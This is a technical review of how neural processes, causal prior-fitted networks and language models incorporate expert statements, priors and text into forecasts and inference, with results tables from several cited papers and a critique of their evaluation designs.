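The left side is the entropy of the prediction. On the right, the first term is the epistemic part and the second is the noise, averaged over the functions that remain possible. An INP has no formula for its distribution over functions, so the experimenters sampled curves, used them to estimate the total entropy and the noise, and subtracted the noise from the total to get the epistemic part.

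Suppose the sampled curves at some x scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the scatter is Gaussian, the epistemic uncertainty is ½ log(1.04/0.04), or 1.63 nats. If a statement halves the scatter, the uncertainty falls to 0.99 nats, so the statement removes 0.64 nats.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared how much a statement about b and a single reading each reduced uncertainty at inputs from −2 to 2. The reading reduced it mainly near its own position. The statement reduced it across the curve, as expected, since b affects every wave, though for an ideal learner x = 0 is an exception. They also judged by eye that the sampled curves approximately matched the stated values of b. A curve with b = 1.33 should complete less than one full wave between −2 and 2, and a curve with b = 5.76 should complete between three and four.

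An overseer could use such a plot to find the inputs where a statement changed the model's confidence, although the experimenters had a different aim. The plot would not show whether the change was justified, because epistemic uncertainty falls whenever the sampled curves agree more closely, and they would also agree if they all had the same wrong frequency.

### Two sentences about a day in Alaska

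No formula generates the temperatures of a real day, so nobody can calculate the correct informed prior. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used readings from a weather station in Aleknagik, Alaska, for 2021 and 2022. They randomly assigned 507 days to training, 108 to validation and 110 to testing. For each day, the model received up to ten readings and predicted all 288 temperatures, one every five minutes.

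One INP received the day's minimum and maximum temperature as two numbers. Another received two sentences that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had written in the style of a weather forecast. One of these texts gives a low of −8.9 °C by late morning, a high of 1.6 °C in the late afternoon and −3.1 °C at midnight. The table shows how much each kind of statement improved the log-likelihood, as a percentage of the score without a statement.

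| Readings | Minimum and maximum | Two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1.1% |

(The paper's running text gives 57.7% and 48.1% for the case without readings. These figures are left over from an earlier version.)

With no readings, the standard errors are 1.8 and 3.0 percentage points, so prose did about as well as the two numbers. This is the best evidence in the paper that a network can learn to turn ordinary English into a useful prior. Prose did slightly better at three and five readings, perhaps because the sentences include the times of the high and low, but the differences are small enough to be chance.

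The percentages are relative gains in log-likelihood, not reductions in error in degrees. Log-likelihood for a continuous quantity has no natural zero, so a relative gain depends on the unit. If a statement raised the average score per reading from −2.00 to −0.73 with temperatures in Celsius, the gain would be 63.5%. In Fahrenheit, every density would be smaller by a factor of 1.8, so the scores would be −2.59 and −1.32, and the same improvement would be 49%. The table is therefore a better guide to whether a statement helped, and to how prose compares with numbers, than to the size of the benefit.

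Much of the gain disappears once the model has one temperature reading. The days come from all seasons, but the model is given only the time of day, not the date. Before the first reading, the uninformed model must therefore allow for both winter and summer temperatures. One reading removes much of that uncertainty, and the date would too. Some of the 60.7% gain probably comes from the sentences indicating roughly how cold the day is, which the model could have learned without an expert.

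The method of choosing readings also affects the later rows. The experimenters drew ten random times from the whole day and gave the model the readings from the earliest ones. On average, the third reading falls at about 6:30 a.m., the fifth just before 11 a.m., and the tenth shortly before 10 p.m. Ten readings therefore cover most of the day, so a statement can add little. The middle rows, where the gain is between 11% and 16%, are closer to a forecaster's real position.

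The INP's predictions sometimes contradicted even simple, correct knowledge. Given the day's minimum and maximum temperatures, it sometimes produced curves that went outside that range, which an ideal learner would never do. An expert who states a maximum of 4 °C therefore can't assume that every sampled curve will stay at or below it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a purpose-built model could enforce the limits exactly.

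### Birds described in numbers and in prose

The bird test compares different forms of knowledge more directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used CUB-200-2011, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They trained the model on 100 kinds and tested it on 50 it had not seen. In each task, the model received up to ten labelled photographs of each of five kinds and had to sort 20 new photographs per kind. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. When the model received no labelled photographs, it had only the statements.

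The photographs pass through CLIP, a network that gives an image and a matching text similar vectors. The INP's decoder turns z into a set of weights for each kind of bird, and uses them to score the photograph's vector. A function in this test is a rule for sorting birds, and the informed prior is a distribution over such rules. The experimenters tried three forms of knowledge:

- *Attributes*: 312 numbers for each kind of bird, covering features such as feather colour and beak shape. Each number is an average over the annotations for all photographs of that kind.
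- *Averaged captions*: the average of the CLIP vectors for many captions that people had written about photographs of that kind.
- *Prose*: a short description of each kind, which GPT-4 wrote from five randomly chosen captions.

| Photographs per kind | No statement | Attributes | Averaged captions | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 87.5% | 87.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 89.1% | 85.1% |
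| 3 | 87.0% | 88.4% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 88.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 89.0% |

Attributes alone did as well as three labelled photographs of each kind of bird. Prose alone did far better than guessing but was 37 percentage points behind the averaged captions. Adding one photograph per kind reduced that gap to 4 points, and adding three reduced it to 1.

The 37-point loss seems to come from something about this prose, or from how the network learned to use it, rather than from readability itself. A paragraph about a bird is readable in a way that an average of CLIP vectors is not, even if every caption behind the average is plain English. But the attributes are readable too, as a table of 312 named features that an ornithologist could check line by line, and they gave the highest accuracy of all when there were no photographs. The loss is greatest when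 there are no labelled examples, which is when an expert would want to inspect the informed prior on its own.

One possible explanation is the amount of information. The attributes and averaged captions draw on all the photographs of each kind of bird, about 59 on average, whereas GPT-4's descriptions draw on only five captions. Captions by different people disagree. Averaging smooths out these disagreements, but GPT-4 sometimes kept them. One of its descriptions gives the same bird a black body and a dull grey coat.

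The training also differed. For attributes and averaged captions, the INP trained from scratch on top of a fixed CLIP image network. For prose, it started from the weights of a trained plain neural process, and the experimenters then adjusted all its components, including CLIP's text encoder. They found this necessary to align the descriptions with the images. The extra training may also have helped the prose model in other ways. In the harder test, with ten kinds of bird, the prose model scored only 33.7% without photographs, but with ten photographs per kind it had the best score, 84.1% against 82.6% for the plain neural process.

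CLIP itself may be part of the problem. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) removed class names from the descriptions in six datasets of similar-looking categories, and CLIP's accuracy fell significantly. This suggests that much of CLIP's apparent skill with descriptions comes from recognising class names, which GPT-4's bird descriptions do not contain. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also notes that standard CLIP prompts rely on category labels and make little use of finer detail. In *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (2024), a manual check found 96% of the assessable sentences about birds to be correct, but CLIP's encoders still needed further training to recognise the features those sentences described, so inaccurate text does not fully explain the problem.

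The averaged captions also went through CLIP and reached 87.4%, which limits how much of the gap CLIP can explain. A more informative experiment would average the vectors of the same five captions given to GPT-4 and train both models in the same way. If the average still did much better, the loss would come from converting the captions to a single piece of prose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report no such comparison, so the 37-point gap combines the effects of wording, information and training.

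### Statements written from the answers

No expert took part in any of these tests. In the sine test, the program that generated each function also supplied the statement. For the Alaskan days, the minimum and maximum came from the temperatures the model had to predict. GPT-4 received 48 of those temperatures, one per half-hour, with instructions to present them as a forecast. The resulting text is a summary written after the event, with details that a real forecaster could not know at midnight, such as a temperature of −3.1 °C 24 hours later.

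The bird statements have a milder form of the same problem. The attributes and averaged captions draw on all photographs of a species, so about a third of the underlying data describes the 20 photographs that the model then has to classify. This probably matters little, because the average over the other photographs would be much the same.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say they used GPT-4 in the weather test because real forecasts would have required web scraping and often disagree with the temperatures that follow. A network can learn what a statement means only if the statements in training agree with the data, so the researchers wanted accurate ones and checked a sample by hand. This is a good reason to train on accurate summaries, but they could still have tested the model on real forecasts, which could have shown how much of the gain remains when forecasts contain ordinary errors. The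 60.7% figure shows how much an accurate statement can help this model, but it is still unclear how much a meteorologist's statement would help.

Work on other forecasting systems suggests that the difference could be large. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on two benchmarks. TimesFM-2.5 forecasts from numbers alone, the language model Gemini-2.0-Flash reads the numbers and an accompanying text, and a combined method has Gemini write code to revise TimesFM's forecast. On CiK, a benchmark with synthetic and very specific texts, the combined method came first and TimesFM last. On TimesX, their own benchmark of real data and texts about real events, the order was reversed. Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the CiK texts, which are so specific that a model can do well by following them as instructions.

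Realistic text did help in some of their tests. When they replaced the event descriptions in an older benchmark with more carefully researched ones, Gemini's forecasting error fell by 7.3%. On TimesX, simple combinations of methods that used the text beat strong competitors. None of these systems is an INP, so the size of the effect may not carry over to INPs. But GPT-4's summaries of Alaskan days, like the CiK texts, are specific and exactly right, and a ranking or a gain measured with such texts may change when the text comes from someone who has not seen the answers.

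*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* treats the expert's pairwise comparisons as noisy, fallible judgments made without access to the new task's data. In the INP's tests, by contrast, every statement was correct apart from GPT-4's occasional errors, so the tests don't include a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong, such as a cold front that never arrives.

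## Structured statements: priors on parameters and partial causal graphs

Some statements, unlike the forecasts for Alaska, have an exact mathematical meaning, so researchers can often work out the correct answer and compare the model's output with it. Two designs use such statements. In one, the expert supplies a probability distribution for each unknown parameter of a model, and in the other, the expert fills in a table of what causes what.

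### A histogram for each parameter

*Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (Chang, Loka and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Amortized Conditioning Engine (ACE), a transformer for tasks that depend on a few named parameters, such as the contact rate and recovery rate in a simulated epidemic. For each parameter, a user can give ACE the exact value (as in the sine test), a distribution over possible values, or nothing. A distribution enters the network in four steps.

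1. The software divides the parameter's possible range into 100 equal bins.
2. It calculates how much probability the expert's distribution gives to each bin, which turns the statement into 100 numbers that sum to one.
3. A small network converts these numbers into a vector, and ACE adds a second learned vector that identifies the parameter.
4. The result joins the context set as one more item, and the transformer's attention layers combine it with the data points.

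The histogram is an accurate prior for the training tasks because of the order in which a program generates them. The program first draws a distribution for each parameter, which is flat in 20% of cases and otherwise a mixture of one or more Gaussians. It then draws the parameter's true value from that distribution and uses the value to simulate data. If a bin holds 30% of the probability, the true value falls in that bin in 30% of such tasks, so the network scores best by using the histogram as its prior.

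An expert can express doubt through the prior. When Chang and colleagues used ACE to search for the lowest point of a function, they gave it a prior for the location but mixed in a flat distribution with a weight of 10%. The search could then leave the expected region if the prior was wrong.

The right answer is also easy to check in simple cases. Suppose an expert expects a quantity to be about 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a single reading, whose noise also has a standard deviation of 0.2, is 1.6. The correct posterior is centred on 1.3. If the expert instead states a standard deviation of 0.4, the centre moves to 1.48.

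The main restriction is that the priors must factorise. ACE takes a separate histogram for each parameter, so the joint prior is the product p(θ₁)p(θ₂)… and can't express dependence between them. For example, an expert may know that two rates are either both high or both low. Each histogram then has two equal peaks, and their product gives half of the probability to cases where one rate is high and the other low, which the expert has ruled out. Chang and colleagues also say that the method is currently limited to a small number of parameters and to smooth priors.

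### Whether the output follows the supplied prior

The first test used data from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation, for which the exact posterior can be computed on a grid. Across 100 examples with random priors, the means and standard deviations of ACE's posteriors were close to the exact ones.

The next test used three simulators and Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 25% (weak) or 10% (strong) of the parameter's range. The table shows the root mean squared error between the true parameters and samples from ACE's posterior.

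| Simulator | No prior | Weak prior | Strong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value that drifts back to its mean | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| An epidemic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A radio signal | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

In the epidemic, the data already determine the parameters, so a prior adds little. For the drifting value, samples from the strong prior alone would have an error of roughly 0.4, judging by its stated spread. With both the data and the prior, ACE's error is 0.27, lower than either gives alone, so it must be using both. However, these priors simulate an unusually well-calibrated expert. Chang and colleagues drew the centre of each prior from a Gaussian around the true value, with the same standard deviation as the prior itself, so the stated uncertainty was exactly right.

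A lower error shows that the prior helped, but not that ACE weighted it correctly. Chang and colleagues checked the weighting with a calibration test on the radio simulator. They drew parameter values from a prior, simulated data from each, and ranked each true value among samples from ACE's posterior. If the posteriors are right, every rank is equally common. Over 100 random priors, the average deviation from this pattern was 0.03 when ACE received the prior and 0.10 when it did not.

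This is good evidence that the histogram works as a prior, but a network that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass the test perfectly. Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of ACE's developers, ran a stricter test in *PriorGuide*. They trained a classifier to distinguish ACE's samples from samples from the correct posterior, where a score of 0.5 means it does no better than chance and 1 means it is always right. With strong priors, the classifier scored 0.56 on the drifting value but 0.92 on the radio signal. ACE's posteriors for the radio signal are therefore easy to distinguish from the correct ones, even though they respond to the prior and do well in the calibration test.

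### Priors supplied after training

ACE can use a new prior because it trained on many others. PriorGuide, the method that gave Yang and colleagues' paper its name, needs no such training. It starts from a network that trained under a single broad prior and uses the identity

p_new(θ | D) ∝ [ p_new(θ) / p_train(θ) ] p_train(θ | D)

where θ stands for the parameters and D for the data. If the expert's prior makes a value three times as probable as the training prior did, its posterior weight triples before rescaling. The underlying network is a diffusion model, which produces samples by removing noise in many small steps, and PriorGuide adjusts each step towards values that the new prior favours.

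PriorGuide thus applies the expert's statement through a formula that people can read, whereas ACE and the INP rely on a learned mapping. The adjustments are still approximate, but extra computation can make them more accurate. PriorGuide also accepts priors that link parameters. Its main condition is that the new prior stay within the region the training prior covered. Outside that region, the ratio in the formula becomes unstable and the network has seen too few examples to be reliable.

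In the classifier test, PriorGuide came closer to the correct posterior than ACE in 17 of 18 combinations of problem and prior. On the radio signal with strong priors, it scored 0.55 and ACE scored 0.92. The results also suggest that factorised priors make ACE less accurate when the expert's prior links the parameters. On a problem with 20 parameters, ACE's score worsened from 0.82 with strong priors to 0.99 with priors that linked the parameters by mixing two competing hypotheses. PriorGuide's score hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.59.

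Yang and colleagues describe two other approaches that, like ACE, train on a range of priors. The Distribution Transformer takes a Gaussian mixture prior and returns a Gaussian mixture posterior. Sensitivity-aware inference lets a user switch between a fixed set of priors to see whether a conclusion depends on the prior.

### A table of causes

A histogram describes the size of a quantity, but an expert may know what causes what. This knowledge matters most for questions about interventions. Patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't, so their records do not directly show what would happen if a doctor prescribed it to everyone. A causal prior-fitted network trains on synthetic causal models, in which the program can set a treatment to any value and record the outcome. The trained network then predicts the effect of an intervention from a table of real observations.

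Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Use What You Know*, gave such a network a second input for what an expert knows about the causes. The input is a matrix with a row and a column for each variable. The entry in row i and column j is

- 1 if variable i is a cause of variable j,
- −1 if variable i is not a cause of variable j,
- 0 if the expert doesn't know.

"Cause" here includes indirect causes, or ancestors in the causal graph. Few people would dispute that smoking causes cancer, but it does so through a chain of biological steps, so a matrix of direct causes would need a −1 in the cell for smoking and cancer if those steps were among the variables. Many entries also follow from the order of events alone, since nothing can cause what came before it.

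Reuter and colleagues illustrate the matrix with a study of infant health. They enter 1 for the effect of the mother's smoking on the baby's bilirubin level and −1 for the reverse. How the mother's hormonal and neurological conditions affect each other is uncertain, so those cells would hold 0. They also enter 1 for the effect of the mother's age on her smoking, reasoning that age comes first and can "plausibly influence" it. Age coming first supports a −1 in the opposite cell, but a plausible influence doesn't quite support a 1. The matrix has no entry for "probably", so an expert with a plausible guess must either overstate it or leave it out.

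### From the matrix to the prediction

The network is a transformer that alternates between comparing rows of the data table (patients, say) and comparing columns (variables). The matrix affects the column comparisons, in which each variable gathers information from the others according to attention scores. Reuter and colleagues add a learned positive number to the score if the expert marked the other variable as a cause, subtract another if the expert marked it as not a cause, and leave the score unchanged if the entry is 0. Suppose the outcome attends equally to two variables, and both learned numbers are 1. If the expert marks the first variable as a cause and the second as not a cause, their shares of attention change from 50% each to 88% and 12%.

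This is the soft version. In the hard version, a variable can't receive any information from variables that the expert has marked as non-causes.

The second route is a graph encoder, which starts with a vector for each variable's role (treatment, outcome or other feature) and updates these vectors along the links in the matrix. Each variable's final vector then scales and shifts its features inside the transformer, much as FiLM does in the INP for the weather test.

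The entries have an exact definition, but the network has to learn from its training tasks how to use them, because neither route contains a rule such as "if T does not cause Y, predict no effect". Training sets a random share of the entries to 0 so that one network can handle full, partial or no knowledge.

### One entry decides the answer

The clearest case has only two variables, a treatment T and an outcome Y, with

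Y = 0.25T + noise

where the noise is Gaussian. T causes Y, but the network sees only a table of values. Suppose that T has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.1. Y then has a variance of 0.1625, and its covariance with T is 0.25. Now take a different world in which Y comes first, with a variance of 0.1625, and T = 1.54Y + noise, with a noise variance of 0.615. Up to rounding, this world has the same variances and the same covariance. These numbers and the means describe a pair of jointly Gaussian variables completely, so the two worlds produce identical data, and a million more rows would not help to tell them apart.

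They give different answers when someone intervenes. If a doctor sets T to 2, the predictions are as follows.

| Expert's statement | Prediction for Y |
|---|---|
| T causes Y (true) | centred on 0.5 |
| Y causes T (false) | centred on 0 |
| none | an even mixture of the two, with a mean of 0.25 |

The samples that Reuter and colleagues plot from their trained network follow this pattern. Without a statement, its predictions reflect both possible directions. The network predicts the true effect when given the correct entry and no effect when given the wrong one, which they point out is the correct inference from a false assumption.

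The data are equally probable under both directions, so by Bayes' theorem they leave the odds unchanged, and the answer depends on what the expert says about the direction. In the sine test, by contrast, ten readings could show that b was not 2.5. An expert's statement therefore has the most influence where the data cannot correct it. This is the best reason to ask an expert, but it also makes the expert's mistakes hard to catch. The model would fit further observations equally well with either entry, so only an experiment on T would reveal the error.

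With the matrix, a colleague can at least read and dispute the decisive assumption. In a network trained only on data with one kind of causal structure, the same assumption is hidden in the training set. The two-variable case is also extreme. Reuter and colleagues note that with a broader range of functions, data can make one direction more probable than the other without proving it, so the conclusion depends on both the expert's knowledge and the data.

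### Results on simulated and semi-synthetic data

Reuter and colleagues compared ways of supplying the matrix on 30,000 simulated datasets with linear relations, Gaussian noise and 2 to 50 variables. Every method beat an otherwise identical network without the matrix. Soft attention, alone or with the graph encoder, did best. Hard attention with the ancestor matrix failed badly at 50 variables. A matrix of direct causes worked about as well as one of ancestors, so experts lose little by giving the information they are more likely to have. A network trained with varying amounts of missing knowledge did almost as well as networks trained only with full knowledge or only with none.

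On 30,000 datasets with more complex relations, the full matrix again improved predictions, and combining soft attention with the graph encoder gave the better log-likelihood. As the experimenters hid more of its entries, the advantage in squared error disappeared.

The gains were reliable but small, largely because of the simulated data. Of 10,000 causal models from the complex generator, only 13% showed a statistically detectable difference between observing a value of T and setting it. Where there is no difference, knowing the causes barely changes the prediction. Nearly all the improvement in squared error came from the 20% of datasets where the difference was largest. An average over all tasks therefore understates how much the matrix helps in the cases where an expert would want it.

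The RealCause benchmark starts from real datasets and simulates the outcomes with and without treatment, so the true effect is known. For this test, the matrix encoded the assumption that the measured features include every common cause of treatment and outcome, and left the relations among the features unknown. The table shows the relative error in the average treatment effect. A model that always predicted no effect would score 1.

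| Dataset | Without ancestry | With ancestry | CausalPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| ACIC | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CPS | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| PSID | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.22 |
| PSID, rebalanced | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Ancestry helped in four of the five rows. The exception was the original PSID data, which has 141 treated and 2,266 untreated people. When Reuter and colleagues kept only 500 of the untreated people, ancestry helped there too.

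CausalPFN, an earlier network that takes no statement as input, did far better throughout. It trained only on data that satisfy the assumption in question, and its training data closely resemble the benchmark. On Reuter and colleagues' own simulated data, their networks were slightly ahead of CausalPFN where the assumption held and much further ahead where it failed. CausalPFN is therefore the better choice for someone who is sure that the assumption holds, while Reuter and colleagues' general network can take as input a statement that it does not. But even with correct ancestry, the general network's error on CPS was 70% of the true effect, too large for most decisions.

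### When the expert is wrong

Reuter and colleagues tested the effect of missing and wrong ancestry information on 100,000 simulated datasets. They started from the full, correct matrix and either hid a share of the entries or reversed their signs. Predictions worsened gradually as they hid more entries and quickly as they reversed more. They advise entering 0 when in doubt.

The advice is sound, but the test's errors differ from a real expert's mistakes. If the signs change one cell at a time, some matrices will show two variables causing each other, which is impossible in these models. A simple program could catch this contradiction before the matrix reached the network. A matrix that is consistent but wrong is more dangerous, as in the two-variable case.

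The network could also learn to allow for mistakes, like the learner in the two-slope example. If 10% of the two-variable statements in training reversed the direction, the network would estimate an effect of 0.225 instead of 0.25 when the expert was right, and 0.025 instead of 0 when the expert wrongly denied an effect of 0.25. This correction is small, and it would require someone to know how often experts are wrong.

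### What formal statements gain and what they leave out

The greatest practical gain from structured statements is that they make training data easy to generate. A program that generates a causal model can also output its ancestry matrix, so every task comes with a correct statement with almost no extra work. Reuter and colleagues trained each network on 1.6 million datasets in about two days on one GPU, whereas the INP had to learn to interpret English statements from 507 days of weather data.

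Simulation can even show what would happen to the same patient with and without a drug. No real dataset contains both outcomes, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, point out that most causal PFNs, including Reuter and colleagues', train on only one outcome per person and so treat the two as independent. If each outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the effect of the drug varies between similar patients with a standard deviation of 0.45. Assuming independence would give 1.41. Danisman and colleagues train on both simulated outcomes instead, which improved the estimates and the stated uncertainty in most of their tests.

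In the same example, a matrix of causes leaves out much of what a doctor may know. The doctor may know that patients who do badly without the drug also tend to do badly with it, but the matrix has no cell for this. Nor can the doctor state how strong an effect is or what shape it has. The network's prior on these comes from the generator, in which more than half of the datasets show almost no correlation between treatment and outcome. An expert could fill in every cell correctly and still get a biased answer, because the generator's prior may not match the real data. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that such an implicit prior can bias causal estimates when it differs from the process behind the data.

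More seriously, Reuter and colleagues assume there are no hidden variables. In the two-variable case, an unmeasured cause of both T and Y could produce the same data even if setting T had no effect on Y. A doctor would often worry about this first, but could not express it in the matrix.

ACE, by contrast, lets its user state degrees of belief and the likely size of an effect, but only for parameters that the developers named before training. Neither design can represent "a cold front will arrive at noon" unless someone has already made the front a variable. The expert, or an assistant, has to translate the knowledge into the available cells or histograms, and the model never receives whatever doesn't fit.

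Müller and colleagues propose a format that would lose less information. The user would write a short program with one function that draws the hidden parameters and another that uses them to generate an example, and the network would make predictions under the prior the program defines. Such a program could include linked parameters, hidden causes and effects of any strength, and it would still have an exact meaning. The network would have to train on a very large number of random programs, and Müller and colleagues did not present a working system. The doctor or forecaster would also have to write code.

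## Language models as learners and as translators of expert text

The INP had few examples from which to learn what a forecaster's English means, and structured statements avoid this problem by not using English. A large language model has already learned much about English, weather and medicine from its training text. Researchers use this knowledge in two ways. In the first, the language model is the learner, and it takes the data and the expert's text in a single prompt and returns a numerical distribution. In the second, the language model translates the text into something explicit, such as a prior on a regression coefficient, and a conventional statistical model then learns from the data.

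### A prompt that returns a distribution

*LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) showed how to get a predictive distribution from a language model without changing its weights. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word, digit or symbol). A number is a short sequence of tokens, so the model also assigns probabilities to numbers.

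1. The prompt begins with the expert's text, such as "A cold front will arrive at noon". The readings follow, one per line, each as a time and a temperature with a comma between them.
2. The last line gives the new time and a comma, so the next tokens should form a temperature.
3. The software multiplies the probabilities of the tokens. The probability of a temperature between 4.0 and 4.1 is p(4) × p(. | 4) × p(0 | 4.). If these are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the product is 0.054.
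4. Dividing by the width of the interval, 0.1, gives a density of 0.54 per degree. Log-likelihood can then score the prediction, just as it scores an INP's.

An end marker after each number keeps 12 separate from 120 and 1,200, which start with the same digits.

These steps give a distribution for one time of day. For a whole afternoon, Requeima and colleagues tried two ways of combining such predictions. The independent version predicts each time separately from the readings D and the text T. The autoregressive version adds each predicted value to the prompt before predicting the next:

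p(y₁, …, y_N | x₁, …, x_N, D, T) = ∏ p(y_n | y₁, …, y_{n−1}, x₁, …, x_n, D, T)

Suppose the afternoon will be 4 °C throughout if the front arrives and 12 °C if it doesn't. Independent samples would jump between 4 and 12 from hour to hour. In the autoregressive version, once a 4 is in the prompt, later values should stay near 4. In an INP, the latent variable z also keeps the values consistent with each other. Autoregressive predictions scored better than independent ones in every order the researchers tried. But the joint probability depends somewhat on the order, so the method may not define a single distribution over functions.

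Given only numerical data, the language model Mixtral-8×7B had a better log-likelihood than a Gaussian process on 10 of 12 synthetic functions. To see what text adds, Requeima and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the same two data points with different descriptions. When they described the data as daily temperatures in Montreal in January, about half of the predicted probability lay below zero. When they changed the month to May, the forecasts moved above zero. When they told the model that a company's share price goes to zero on day 30, the sampled prices did so.

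In another test, a version of Mixtral predicted American house prices from ten examples. Adding numbers for income, living space and so on improved its predictions only when the numbers were labelled. Ten examples are too few for the model to work out what an unlabelled column means, but the label "Living Space" lets it use what it already knows about houses.

### Forecasts that need the text

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) tested the use of text more systematically in *Context is Key*. Their benchmark, CiK, on which Liu and colleagues' combined method came first, has 71 tasks, nearly all based on real data. They wrote the text for each task by hand so that the numbers alone would not be enough for a good forecast. In one task, the text says that a cash machine will be inaccessible for some days, and the researchers set withdrawals on those days to zero. The score measures the error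 of the whole forecast distribution, with extra weight on the period the text concerns and a penalty for breaking any limits the text states.

Llama-3.1-405B reduced its error by 67.1% when it received the text. Its error score of 0.159 was about half that of the best purely numerical forecaster in the test, and LLM Processes with Llama-3-70B scored 0.236. GPT-4o ranked best on average across tasks but had a worse score of 0.274, because a few of its forecasts missed by at least five times the range of the true values. One of these failures involved a text with scientific notation.

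*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with newer models but averages over the tasks differently, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Numbers only | Numbers and text | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 | 76% |

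Without text, all three did about as well as Chronos-Large, a specialised numerical forecaster (0.492). Their advantage therefore comes from the text.

Ashok and colleagues also had each model explain how the text should affect the forecast before making it. They wrote a reference explanation for every task, and a panel of three language models judged whether the model's explanation contained the key points of the reference. A forecast counted as improved if the text at least halved the error in the relevant period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with both a correct explanation and an improved forecast on 75% of tasks. But every model sometimes explained the effect correctly and then failed to improve its forecast, which they call the "Execution Gap". No model improved its forecast after giving a wrong explanation. An overseer can therefore treat a wrong explanation as a warning,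 though a correct one is only weak evidence that the forecast follows it.

In Ashok and colleagues' correction method, a numerical model produces a forecast and a language model revises it using the text. This makes the influence of the text easier to see, because a person can compare the forecast before and after the revision. Ashok and colleagues proposed the method to improve accuracy. With forecasts from Chronos-Large as the starting point, GPT-5.2's error fell from 0.271 to 0.167.

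CiK shows what models can do with text that is relevant and true. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), which uses a language model to generate extra numerical inputs for a forecaster, notes that CiK's numerical histories are insufficient by design. Ordinary text is often less useful. In *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*, Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) suspected that forecasters often fail to benefit from text because the text in their datasets contains little that helps. They gave Llama-3.3-70B both the past and the future of a series and had it write a scenario that would explain the change. For the test set, GPT-5.2 made forecasts with and without each scenario, and the researchers kept only the scenarios that reduced its error.

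The resulting collection has 7.4 million training examples and 904 test examples. A forecaster trained on it consistently beat Chronos, the numerical model it extends, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark of real data. But the scenarios, like GPT-4's summaries of Alaskan days, were written with access to the correct answers. The scenarios that GPT-5.2's test rejected made other language models' forecasts worse, especially those of larger models. Models that are better at interpreting text may therefore be more vulnerable to misleading text.

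In all these tests, the model receives the relevant text. *Dr-CiK* (2026) instead requires it to find the text in a collection of documents. A person checking such a forecast would also have to check which text the model chose.

### From a sentence to a prior on a coefficient

Statisticians have long obtained priors by interviewing experts, which is called prior elicitation. It takes time, and the experts usually need some training in probability. *LLM-BI* (2025) uses a language model to translate a user's stated beliefs into a prior. In its example, a user strongly believes that the slope of a regression line is positive, guesses 1.5 or 2, and thinks a value above 10 is very unlikely. The language model must return one of four standard distributions and its parameters.

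The sentence leaves room for interpretation. A normal distribution centred on 1.75 with a standard deviation of 1 gives negative slopes a probability of 4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the probability is 28%, which hardly matches "strongly believe". The user can see which standard deviation the language model chose and, if it is 3, change it to 1 before the regression uses any data.

From there on, the calculation follows a known formula. For a single coefficient on a standardised feature, the posterior mean is

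(m/τ² + nb/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

where m and τ are the prior's mean and standard deviation, b is the estimate from n examples alone, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If τ is 1, σ is 2 and there are four examples, the two sources have equal weight and the answer lies halfway between m and b. In an INP, by contrast, both the translation of the statement and its combination with the data take place inside a network.

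*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of every coefficient in a linear model. It repeats the request with 100 paraphrased task descriptions and mixes the answers into one prior. Its most convincing test used private data from home sensors, with 371 days on which clinicians had established whether a person with dementia had a urinary tract infection. With the elicited prior, the linear model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior.

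They then added to the prompt that people with an infection wake more at night and use the bathroom more, and that earlier infections make another more likely. The priors for all three coefficients shifted upward. Accuracy improved only a little, because GPT-3.5-turbo's earlier priors already reflected these relationships. The effect of the added facts was therefore visible in the explicit priors but barely in the accuracy figures.

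Capstick and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo uses its stated prior when it makes predictions itself. They told it to predict as a linear model would, then worked out which coefficients would produce its predictions. The implied priors differed from the stated ones on all five real datasets and were often centred near zero. Its response to data was close to Bayesian updating on one dataset and clearly different on another. A language model's stated prior is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will predict. AutoElicit avoids this because its regression uses the stated prior directly.

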